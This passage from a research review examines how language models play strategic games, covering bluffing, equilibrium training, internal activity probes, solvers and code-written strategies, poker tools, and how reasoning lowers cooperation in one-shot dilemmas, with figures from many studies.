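Bluffing rates in the models' real answers ranged from 48% to 64% and did not converge. The first release presented a drift in the recorded rate towards 34% over the rounds as convergence to equilibrium, but invented moves, none of which were bluffs, had pulled that rate down. A bluffing rate fitted separately to each model predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium the researchers tried.

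Pechon-Elkins and Chun also reversed their earlier finding that plainer descriptions of the bluffing game stopped models from bluffing. The bluffing rates of zero they had reported came from missing data. Claude Haiku 4.5 actually bluffed about 59% of the time under all three descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini went from 8% with the original story to at least 65% with the plainer ones. GPT-4o-mini's rate under any one description is therefore a poor measure of its strategic skill.

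### Training on economics and on games

If models can learn to calculate, training on strategic problems should bring their play closer to equilibrium in games they haven't practised. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Like an Economist* with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They collected 2,100 economics problems, including questions on equilibrium and repeated games, and kept 300 for testing. They trained the model without having it play any games, first on 868 worked solutions from a larger model, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

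The model's score on the test problems rose from 145 of 300 to 186. Two copies of it then played each of the ten games used by Hua and colleagues 20 times. The share of runs that ended in equilibrium rose from 59% to 69%. That is more than sampling error would usually produce, but nearly three quarters of the improvement came from two games, Wait-Go, where the rate rose from 25% to 65%, and Hot-Cold, where it rose from 65% to 95%. In Trigame, the rate fell from 65% to 50%.

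Zhou and colleagues conclude that training gave the model a general bias towards equilibrium. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because several of the test games are famous and the training problems taught the relevant theory. In a separate set of games against GPT-4o-mini, the trained model won 56% of its matches, compared with 49% before training, but with ten matches per game that difference could easily be due to chance. It lost every match of Nim, in which players take turns removing objects, while a model of the same size without reasoning training won 70%. Zhou and colleagues set the Nim losses aside because the game has a formula for winning and doesn't depend on incentives, but the winning move in Nim is still a best response.

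The earlier reasoning training seems to have had a larger effect. Before it was trained on any economics problems, the reasoning model reached equilibrium in 79% of games with alternating turns, compared with 32% for a related model without reasoning training. In simultaneous games, the two models reached equilibrium 39% and 37% of the time. OpenAI's o1 showed a similar pattern in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

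Developers can also train models by having them play against themselves. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on zero-sum games to improve general reasoning. *MARSHAL* (2025) trains on cooperative and competitive games and, according to Nie and colleagues, improves results on unfamiliar games and reasoning tasks. Better results don't necessarily mean lower exploitability, though, since a model can learn to beat the opponents it meets without approaching equilibrium.

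Nie and colleagues also prove that a model learns nothing from one simple form of self-play in zero-sum games. In this form, a single answer contains strategies for both players, and the training program scores it once as the row player and once as the column player. If the answer earns a reward of r in one role, it earns −r in the other, so the two updates to its probability cancel exactly. Systems that keep the players' answers separate avoid this problem.

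### Signals inside the models

We can't always tell from a model's choices whether it recalled or calculated them, so Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, recorded the internal activity of four open models while they played. The models played all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Most of these games have no famous name, but the models' choices still matched game theory's recommendation 71 to 89% of the time.

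A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity which action the model's own payoffs favoured, assuming the opponent chose at random. It scored 0.77 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did no better than chance at identifying which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. This suggests that the models may simply compare the average payoffs of their own actions, rather than recall a solution or work out an equilibrium.

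Choosing the action with the highest average payoff often works. In a prisoner's dilemma, it leads to defection without any need to predict what the partner will do. But it can fail when the opponent is predictable. Suppose Top pays 4 against Left and 2 against Right, while Bottom pays 1 and 3. Top has the higher average, but if Right is the opponent's dominant strategy, the best response is Bottom. The three models without reasoning training tended to follow the average even when the recommended action was different. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, was right nearly every time in games that can be solved by eliminating dominated actions.

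A model can contain a signal without using it. After accounting for the payoffs, Ferraz and colleagues found that the signal's strength predicted choices in only one model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. Artificially strengthening the signal in both versions of Qwen2.5 shifted preference towards the better action in all nine games where each player had a dominant strategy, but had no reliable effect in games with several equilibria or no equilibrium in fixed actions. Results for Llama 3.1 were mixed, and the researchers did not try this on GPT-OSS. The Qwen results are therefore some causal evidence of calculation, but only of a very simple kind.

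### Where the objection still holds

The case that models recall answers rather than calculate them is strongest for models of up to about 9 billion parameters that must give an equilibrium without writing out their working. They fail even on payoff tables for small, unnamed games, and training raises their scores but doesn't make them reliable on games with five or more actions. Greater size doesn't solve the problem for models that answer directly, since Qwen3-32B still reproduced human habits when the payoffs no longer justified them.

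The objection is much weaker for reasoning models, even some small ones. A 7-billion-parameter model found the right ultimatum threshold, but one model and one rule are only weak evidence. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B provide stronger evidence because they usually found the best response in Zhang and Sarkar's newly designed games when told how the opponent reasoned. For frontier models, the generated card games rule out recall as the main explanation of good play.

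In those games the models chose moves, but Nie and colleagues asked for complete mixed strategies. Finding a best response to a known strategy requires calculating one average payoff per action. Finding an equilibrium requires choosing both players' probabilities so that neither can gain by changing strategy, which becomes much harder as the table grows. A frontier model with time to reason would probably do far better than 2% on five-by-five tables, since the calculation is routine mathematics. Nie and colleagues did not test such a model. The results from the card games and the altered textbook games also don't show how large a table it could solve unaided.

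## Giving models solvers and strategy-writing tools

A model that can't work out an equilibrium can use a *solver*, a program that computes equilibria or best responses from a formal description of a game. The model can then play a strategy it could not have found unaided, provided it describes the situation correctly and follows the solver's answer.

### From a situation to a move

Suppose a company has two warehouses and one night guard. North holds goods worth $6,000 and South holds goods worth $3,000. Every night a thief raids one of them and takes everything, unless the guard is there. The company asks a language model where to send the guard.

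The model first describes the situation as a game between the company and the thief. Each picks a warehouse, and the payoffs are what the thief takes and the company loses.

| | Guard at North | Guard at South |
|---|---|---|
| **Raid North** | 0 | 6 |
| **Raid South** | 3 | 0 |

The model passes this table to a solver. If the guard is at North with probability q, the thief expects 6(1 − q) from raiding North and 3q from raiding South. The company does best when the two are equal, so the solver returns q = 2/3 and an average loss of 2. A random number generator then draws a number between 0 and 1, say 0.41. This is below 2/3, so the model writes a message sending the guard to North tonight. The model uses a generator because the choices models make on their own follow predictable patterns.

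The model also has to decide whether to ask the solver for the equilibrium strategy, which is safe against any thief, or a best response to this thief's past raids.

Suppose the model misreads the inventory and enters 3 for North. The solver returns an even split, an expected loss of 1.5 and an exploitability of zero, but those figures are correct only for the mistaken table. A thief who raids North every night takes 3 on average, 50% more than the 2 he would take under the right strategy. Smaller errors do much less harm. Entering 5.5 for North raises the worst-case loss only from 2 to about 2.12.

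Leaving out an action can be worse than getting a number wrong. If the company has a third warehouse with goods worth 4 and the model leaves it out, the guard never goes there and the thief can take 4 every night. The correct strategy for all three warehouses would limit the average loss to about 2.67 a night.

### Solvers for conversations

Negotiations don't come with a payoff table, so analyzing one with game theory requires turning the conversation into a game. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) did this for debates, meeting scheduling and fruit trading between two copies of Google's PaLM 2. Each action was an instruction from a short list, such as to propose a particular day or to sound assertive or submissive. PaLM 2 wrote messages following each instruction, which produced a tree of possible conversations, and then estimated what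 each side gained from each conversation.

The solver used *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). This method plays through the tree many times and adds up, at each decision, how much more each alternative would have earned. It then chooses among the alternatives with positive totals in proportion to those totals, and returns the average of its strategies over all rounds. A program drew an instruction from the resulting probabilities and added it to the model's prompt.

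The table shows averages over 200 generated games. The first column shows how much a player gained by adopting the solver's advice when neither side had been using it. The second shows how much players could still gain by abandoning the advice when both sides followed it.

| | Gain from adopting the advice | Gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
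| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The advice was therefore close to an equilibrium, at least among the listed instructions. But both columns use PaLM 2's estimates of the payoffs. When Gemp and colleagues compared these kinds of estimates with known answers, the larger version of PaLM 2 was off by 6 to 7% of the possible range on average, and by 11 to 14% when the two sides had reached a deal. The smaller version was off by 29% in scheduling and 55% in fruit trading. In one conversation, the larger model wrongly concluded that two traders had agreed to a swap. Errors like this one and the misread inventory can't be detected from the solver's own figures.

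The model also often didn't follow its instructions. PaLM 2 was given only the messages and had to identify which day the larger version had been told to propose. It was right 26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. For tone, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 33%. This limits how much the solver's choice can matter, but it doesn't invalidate the solution, because the tree contains what the model wrote after each instruction.

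### Workflows without a solver

Hua and colleagues gave models a workflow but no solver, so the models still had to do the arithmetic themselves. For games with simultaneous moves, the workflow was to find each player's best reply to every action of the other. For games with alternating turns, it was to use backward induction, which works out the last move first. The table shows how often two copies of a model reached equilibrium in the ten games without talking to each other.

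| Model | Without workflow | With workflow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 71% |
| o1 | 78% | 81% |

(These are averages of the results for the separate games. Some of the averages printed in the paper differ, including 69% for GPT-4o with the workflow.)

The reasoning model, o1, had the least to gain from the workflow. It did worse with the workflow in only one game, in which two competing firms choose how much to produce. Its rate in that game fell from seven runs in ten to three, which could easily be chance with so few runs.

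The workflow didn't prevent calculation errors. In the escalation game, a country can back down for a payoff of 0 or escalate. If it escalates, its rival's best reply is to escalate too, leaving the first country with −1, so it should back down. Claude 3 Opus followed the workflow but still concluded that a chance of 1 or −1 was better than a certain 0, an error a real solver would not make. It reached equilibrium in only three of ten runs.

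Better calculation also didn't help players choose among several equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes and a game in which two drivers meet at a junction, the four models together reached equilibrium in 35 of 80 runs without the workflow and 27 of 80 with it. Four rounds of conversation raised these counts to 61 and 62. Using solvers would leave the same problem, because two players' solvers can return different equilibria that are both correct. But in the stag hunt, where one equilibrium is better for both players, the workflow raised every model's equilibrium rate to 100%.

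Hua and colleagues designed another workflow for dividing books, hats and balls when neither side knows how much the other values them. The model starts with every possible set of values for its opponent and revises their probabilities whenever the opponent rejects an offer. It then considers the divisions that might leave neither side preferring the other's share, and proposes the one that is best for itself. When both sides used this workflow, all three models tested reached a deal every time, and the two sides together earned 12.1 to 12.3 points out of a possible 12.5. Without it, the totals were 11.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.1 for GPT-4o and 5.7 for Claude 3 Opus. The researchers did not run o1 with the workflow, partly because of the cost.

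This workflow looks for fair deals, which aren't necessarily best responses, and an opponent can exploit that. When only one copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it, the copy without it earned more, 6.57 to 4.88 when the workflow user spoke first and 6.39 to 5.70 when it spoke second. Hua and colleagues conclude that for this model, choosing whether to use the workflow is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

That conclusion seems to rest on a misprint. The paper's payoff matrix lists 5.07 for a second speaker who uses the workflow against an opponent who doesn't, but its results list 5.70, and only that figure fits the reported joint total. Without the workflow, the second speaker would earn 5.57. With the corrected number, the only equilibrium is for the second speaker to use the workflow and the first not to. However, the 0.13-point difference between 5.70 and 5.57 is too small over 44 negotiations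 to establish either conclusion.

### Language models inside game-solving algorithms

Some games have too many strategies to list in a table. An algorithm can instead start with a few, find a good response to them, add it, and repeat. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, had Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters suggest the responses. They tried three versions, which differ in what the model responds to:

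- *Iterated best response* uses only the latest strategy.
- *Fictitious play* uses an equal mixture of all earlier strategies.
- *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) use the equilibrium of the strategies found so far.

The first two versions simulate games to select the best suggestions, while PSRO adds the suggestion the model makes most often. The table shows the exploitability of the resulting strategies in three games. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among battlefields. In the tennis coach game, each coach decides the order in which four players face the rival team. In the all-pay auction, every bidder pays, including the losers.

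| | Iterated best response | Fictitious play | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

Iterated best response did badly because it cycled, like a rock-paper-scissors player who answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. In Colonel Blotto, its strategies repeated every three rounds. The other two versions usually avoid this by retaining older strategies, though neither was better in every game.

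Low exploitability wasn't always a sign of skill. When Llama 2 played Colonel Blotto without an algorithm, it was hard to exploit because it chose almost at random among all 45 allocations. The two allocations it chose most often left two battlefields empty, so they could never win.

Kempinski and colleagues also prove that a simplified PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting each possible strategy, because the list of strategies ends up containing all of them. A random strategy generator would also meet this condition, and a better model only shortens the search.

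### Strategies written as code

Newer models can write a whole strategy as a program, which people can read before using it. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 2.5 Pro into the PSRO loop and gave it either the code of the opponents in the current equilibrium or a description of them. In some versions, the model could revise a program based on its results. They tested the final strategies in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 older programs, mostly from past competitions.

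| Strategy | Average winnings | Loss to the most damaging opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, opponents described | 130 | 67 |
| Up to ten revisions, opponents described | 99 | 32 |
| Up to ten revisions, opponents' code shown | 160 | 38 |
| Evolutionary search over many programs | 51 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B predicting moves directly | 193 | 67 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −109 | 423 |

Choosing each throw at random would average zero and could not be exploited. The evolutionary search came closest to being unexploitable, but it had the lowest average payoff of the strategies based on language models. It selected for strategies that beat the strong ones from previous rounds, which created little pressure to exploit weak ones. Gemma 3 predicted each opponent's next throw from the history and played the best response to that prediction. This produced the highest average payoff, but it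 lost more to its worst opponent than the evolutionary search did.

A model that writes strategies as code need not play selfishly. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrites a single program that every player in a social dilemma runs. The feedback it uses can include measures of how well the group did. Each rewrite changes everyone's behaviour at once, so the best shared program may be one that any single player would gain by abandoning.

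Models can also improve the solvers. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the code of CFR while a program ran each version on four small games and favoured the versions with low exploitability. Across those four games and 14 others, the resulting solver had the lowest exploitability in 15 and ranked in the top three in the rest.

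The model's most important change was to leave the first 500 rounds out of the average, since early strategies are poor. Without that change, exploitability in a typical unseen game was about 100 times higher. All the tests lasted 1,000 rounds, so the 500-round cutoff may be specific to that length. Other additions barely helped outside the four original games. When Li and colleagues removed them by hand, exploitability rose about sixfold in the original games but fell by about a quarter in the new ones. The model had partly fitted its solver to the games used to develop it, and people had to find out which parts would generalise.

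CFR has to work through an entire game, which is impossible for large ones. *Tree search* instead simulates possible continuations from the current position and spends most of its time on promising moves. In Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, models wrote a search program meant to work in any game, together with hints for each particular game based on its rules. Good hints could make a poor search program look strong, so the researchers also ran a standard search program with the same hints and scored

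(new program's payoff − standard program's payoff) / (highest possible payoff − standard program's payoff)

If the standard program earns 0.2 out of a possible 1 and the new one earns 0.6, the score is 0.5. The researchers tested the resulting programs against 15 established versions of tree search in more than 400 games and simulated environments. Their main example, chosen as the most consistent of several independent runs, ranked first in all four groups of tests. These rankings measure success against other search programs, not distance from equilibrium, and standard tree search can't minimise exploitability in games such as poker.

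### A small model with a poker solver

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, compared training a model to play poker with training it to use a solver. Their model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and no reasoning training. The first version learned from about 5,000 examples of solver moves with written explanations, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards based on a solver's regrets. The second learned to call a program that returned the solver's move, the hand's chance of winning and other figures. The table shows the average number of chips won or lost over 100 games against each of four game-playing programs. (Leduc hold'em is a simplified poker game with six cards.)

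| | Leduc hold'em | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −73.0 | −121.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without a solver | −40.5 | −77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to use a solver | +6.8 | +45.0 |
| o4-mini, no solver | −2.6 | −42.2 |

With the solver, a small model overtook o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Training without the solver mostly changed how the model explained itself. Another model graded its reasoning in Leduc hold'em on a scale of 0 to 2. Training raised the score for using game-theoretic principles from 0.95 to 1.93, but the score for factual accuracy only from 0.86 to 1.06. Larger models made factual errors too. GPT-4o favored folding a king and a ten as a weak hand, though a calculator gave the hand about a 60% chance of winning.

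The solver-equipped model lost 3 chips to a CFR program in Leduc hold'em and 5 to a neural-network version of CFR in Texas hold'em. Dai and colleagues attribute these losses to occasional failures in calling the tool. The losses may also be due to luck, because results over 100 games vary widely. In Texas hold'em, o4-mini lost 105 chips to one program and won 111 from another. A model that copies a CFR solver's moves should roughly break even against CFR anyway.

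### Which errors remain

A solver nearly eliminates arithmetic errors. A random number generator lets a model mix strategies properly, but only if the model uses it, and Gemma 4 seldom did in one of Foster's games. A model can still describe the game incorrectly, and these mistakes can be harder to notice because the solver returns a precise answer even when the description is wrong.

More capable models should make fewer of these mistakes. The larger PaLM 2 model estimated payoffs far better than the smaller one, and both are now several generations old. Skill alone isn't enough to choose among several equilibria, because one player's skill can't determine what the other will do. The players also need communication, a shared convention, or an equilibrium they both prefer.

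### The model or the whole system

With its solver, Qwen2.5-7B plays poker roughly as classical game theory predicts, and anyone playing against the combined system should rely on that prediction. But this result is weak evidence for the optimiser view of language models, because the model loses heavily without the solver, and a simple program that copied the solver's moves would play just as well.

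The solver also takes the payoffs as given. If a model enters payoffs that give enough weight to its partner's points, the solver will recommend cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, the workflow determined the payoffs for the model. After four rounds of conversation, the three standard models ended in mutual defection in 1 of 30 prisoner's dilemmas. With a workflow that told them to look for an equilibrium, they did so in 28 of 30. These rates don't show whether the workflow corrected a mistake or overrode a preference for cooperation.

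Better base models will probably make step-by-step workflows unnecessary before they make solvers unnecessary. The workflow already helped o1 little, and the frontier models of 2026 don't need such guidance to respond well to a known opponent in small card games. Outside help still seems to matter in full-size poker, where GPT-5.5 lost less with expert advice. Models also still need a random number generator to play mixed strategies. A model that can write and run code could build its own solver when needed, then use code to sample moves from the resulting strategy.

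## Reasoning and cooperation in one-shot dilemmas

A reasoning model should easily find the dominant strategy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but whether it then defects depends on its objective. Li and Shirado compared five pairs of models, and in each pair the model with reasoning cooperated less than the one without. The drop ranged from almost nothing to a complete switch to defection, and reasoning may not account for all of it.

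### Prompting GPT-4o to reason

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game, in which keeping 100 points earns 50 more than contributing them. They ran 100 trials per condition. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed 96% of the time. In the other conditions, it first had to fill in a list with a fixed number of reasoning steps. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with 15. Most of the drop came with the first few steps, so whether the model reasoned at all seems to have mattered more than how long it reasoned.

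In one five-step answer, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and then allowed for uncertainty while maximising self-interest. The comparison is arithmetic, but the self-interest is an assumption the model added, because the prompt never told it to maximise its own points.

Li and Shirado also tried reflection, in which GPT-4o saw its first answer and could revise it. This lowered cooperation by 57.7%, to about 40%. That is weaker evidence, because nearly all the first answers were cooperative. If GPT-4o tends to change its answer when asked to reconsider, that alone would lower its cooperation rate. Running the same test on a model that starts by defecting would show whether reflection ever raises cooperation.

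### Five pairs of models

The next experiment compared models with and without built-in reasoning, again with 100 trials per game. It added the dictator game, in which the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none and cannot affect the decision.

| | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
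| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 100% | 64% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 10% | 0% | 0% |

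All 15 comparisons go in the same direction, but reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for defection. DeepSeek V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 with it.

Part of the drop may come from how the options were labelled. In both games with two options, cooperating was always Option A, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they didn't randomise the order. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that models can favour whichever action is labelled A. If reasoning weakens that bias, it will lower the cooperation rate even if the model is otherwise just as inclined to cooperate. Label bias can't explain everything, because the dictator game has no labelled options and giving fell there in every pair too. But for most pairs, giving fell much less than cooperation did in the two-option games.

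The dictator game also shows that o1 was not simply maximising its points. It gave nothing in 16% of trials, and its average and standard deviation are exactly what they would be if it had given half in the rest. So o1 apparently gave away 50 points with nothing in return 84% of the time, yet it refused to give anything in 84% of prisoner's dilemmas.

If o1 put a fixed weight on its partner's points, it would give more readily in the prisoner's dilemma than in the dictator game, which is the opposite of what it did. Gifts double in the prisoner's dilemma, so a player should give if its partner's points count for more than half as much as its own. Gifts don't grow in the dictator game, so the partner's points would have to count at least as much as the player's own. o1's choices fit better with a player who prefers equal outcomes and expects its partner to keep its points. Splitting the points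 makes the dictator game equal, and keeping them makes the prisoner's dilemma equal if the partner does the same. Li and Shirado didn't ask the models what they expected their partners to do, so this is only one possible explanation.

### Paying to punish

Three more games tested whether models would give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In the ultimatum game, the model stated the smallest offer it would accept from a partner dividing 100 points. In second-party punishment, the model had just given its partner 50 points and received nothing, and could spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner. Third-party punishment offered the same choice after one stranger had taken points from another. A player who cares only about points and expects no further interaction accepts any positive offer and never spends points to punish.

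| | Ultimatum: lowest acceptable share | Second-party: punished | Third-party: punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 22% | 79% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 22% | 74% | 100% |
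| Qwen3-30B | 28% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 21% | 57% | 59% |

Reasoning moved the models towards the classical prediction in 11 of these 15 comparisons. The exceptions are DeepSeek and Claude in the ultimatum and third-party games. R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, fits the prediction very badly in those two games, but perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, where it never cooperated. In every third-party trial, R1 paid to punish a stranger's offence, although this earned it nothing.

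The prompt described future interaction as uncertain, and the chance of meeting again could make punishing a partner worthwhile. It also makes cooperation easier to justify. Suppose the partner cooperates until the model defects, then always defects. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with this partner earns 200 points a round, while defecting earns 300 once and 100 in each later round. Cooperation is then a best response if the chance of another round is always at least one half. A model that cooperated in these trials may therefore have done so because later rounds were possible, even though none were played.

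### What each comparison shows about cause

These results come from different kinds of comparison, and "reasoning reduces cooperation" means something different in each.

When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to write out steps, they changed only the instruction, so the instruction caused the drop in cooperation in that model. Calculating payoffs may not be the reason, because a request for numbered steps may also make the game look like an exam question, where the textbook answer is to defect. Li and Shirado also asked again whenever GPT-4o wrote the wrong number of steps, so the answers they counted were a slightly selected sample. A useful control would ask for the same number of steps on something other than payoffs, such as what the other players might want.

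The comparisons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B vary only the thinking budget. In the prisoner's dilemma, thinking lowered cooperation by 4 percentage points in Claude and by 100 in Qwen. Thinking can evidently make a cooperative model defect, but the size of the effect depends on the model, as the developer view predicts. In Affonso's games, most of them repeated, thinking barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate, which was 28.5% without thinking and 26.5% with it.

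Comparing a model at low and high effort is less informative than comparing it with thinking off and on. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two models wrote almost the same amount on arithmetic problems at every effort setting, and that the setting made only a modest difference on longer tasks. The setting seems to limit how much a model can reason, not determine how much it does. A model that defects equally often at low and high effort may therefore have reasoned for the same length of time in both cases.

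In each of the remaining pairs, the developer trained the two models differently: GPT-4o and o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version, and DeepSeek V3 and R1. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 79, 93 and 3 points lower in the reasoning models, respectively. Someone choosing between GPT-4o and o1 can use the 79-point difference directly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since o1 also thinks before each answer and is seven months newer.

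To isolate the effect of reasoning training, a developer would need to train two copies of one model, giving one reasoning training and the other an equal amount of different training, then test both with and without written reasoning. If the reasoning-trained copy defected more than the other even without written reasoning, the training itself would have changed its behaviour. Li and Shirado couldn't run this test because they worked with finished commercial and open models.

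### The human finding behind the phrase

Li and Shirado took the phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from a 2012 study of people by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. Participants in a four-person public goods game contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. The proposed explanation, the *social heuristics hypothesis*, is that cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, where they meet again, so it becomes a habit that they carry over into one-shot games with strangers. People who stop to think may notice that cooperating doesn't benefit them in these games.

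Later evidence is mixed. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) found no such effect in the same kind of game. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications, with 3,596 participants in 12 countries according to the Association for Psychological Science. Contributions under time pressure were 0.37 percentage points lower than with a forced delay, whereas in the original data they were 8.6 points higher. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as the original study had done, contributions under time pressure were 10.37 points higher.

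But 66% of the people under time pressure had exceeded the time limit, and excluding them can create a difference between the conditions even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, and everyone else decides slowly and contributes 50%, whatever the instructions. The average is 53% in both conditions. Excluding the slow people from the time-pressure condition raises its average to 60%, although time pressure changed nobody's decision.

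Meta-analyses disagree as well. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) covered 67 studies and supported the intuitive cooperation hypothesis. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, by Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, covered 82 experiments with 29,087 participants, and the average effect disappeared after they excluded six experiments that manipulated emotions. Individual studies also differ. *Is intuition really cooperative?* found more cooperation under time pressure after taking steps to enforce the time limits. Strømland and Torsvik's *Intuitive Prosociality* tested a representative sample of 1,390 Norwegians and found no overall effect of time limits on giving by people new to the dictator game.

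*When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the effect differs between people by having 652 participants divide points among four people. Longer decisions were associated with slightly less generous choices, but only among participants who said they often see things from others' points of view. The study didn't control how long participants took, so this is a correlation. The pattern resembles the contrast between Claude and Qwen, where the effect of thinking also depended on the model.

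The phrase is only an analogy when applied to language models. Li and Shirado's measurements don't depend on the human finding and can't help confirm it.

### One-shot dilemmas in 2026

By 2026, most models defected in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reasoned, at least when told to maximise their own points. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four dilemmas. The five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the fourth, a three-player public goods game.

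The traveler's dilemma, one of the four games, has no dominant strategy. Two players each claim between $2 and $5. If the claims differ, the lower claimant receives their claim plus $2, and the other receives the lower claim minus $2. The best reply to $5 is $4, the best reply to $4 is $3, and the best reply to $3 is $2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2, though they would each get $5 if both claimed $5. The newer models defected in this game too, which takes either several steps of reasoning or prior knowledge of the game.

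Tewolde and colleagues conclude that defection is no longer specific to reasoning models. Their best evidence comes from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off, which had to give its decision without any explanation. Their other standard model, a newer Qwen3-30B, is weaker evidence because the prompt asked it to reason step by step. They speculate that developers now train even standard models on text written by reasoning models, which is how Kader and Lee expected the skill to spread.

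These results don't show that models have become more selfish since GPT-4o. CoopEval gave the models a goal, so it mostly tests how well they pursue it, while Li and Shirado's cooperation rates also reflect what a model does by default.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma, though each condition had only ten samples.

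By contrast, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several of its models cooperated more than people did, even when the options had neutral colour names and the instructions discouraged explicit game-theoretic reasoning. It used a single human dataset and one set of payoffs, and such comparisons depend heavily on which human data is used. Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In *Homo cooperans* (2026), which covered 101,123 people in 125 countries, about two thirds cooperated in a two-player experiment. A model that cooperates half the time is therefore more cooperative than people by the first figure but less by the second.

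A proper update of Li and Shirado's experiment would give current models a single decision with no stated goal, switch reasoning off and on, and shuffle the options. CoopEval's comparison of Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning comes closest, but it can't measure a drop in cooperation because the model already defected without reasoning.

### What written reasoning reveals

To find out why models defect, Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each written explanation for 15 possible justifications, using a method from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In the one-shot dilemmas, only a few answers, all from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, mentioned trust, social welfare or any other argument for cooperating. This is consistent with the models calculating payoffs, but the prompt had told them to maximise their points, so the explanations may partly repeat that instruction.

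Models don't always act on a correct calculation. GPT-4o sometimes identified the dominant action and then randomised to "stay unpredictable". In matching pennies, some of Foster's models worked out the right mixture and then settled on one action. In both cases, someone who read only the reasoning would have predicted the wrong move.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private thoughts that models wrote before acting in a task where helping others didn't lower their own payoff. Explicit reasoning in favour of withholding help appeared in 39.3% of the thoughts from OpenAI's o3 and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 therefore can't have been avoiding the loss of payoff that comes with cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. According to the study, the reasons a model writes may justify its choice without having caused it.

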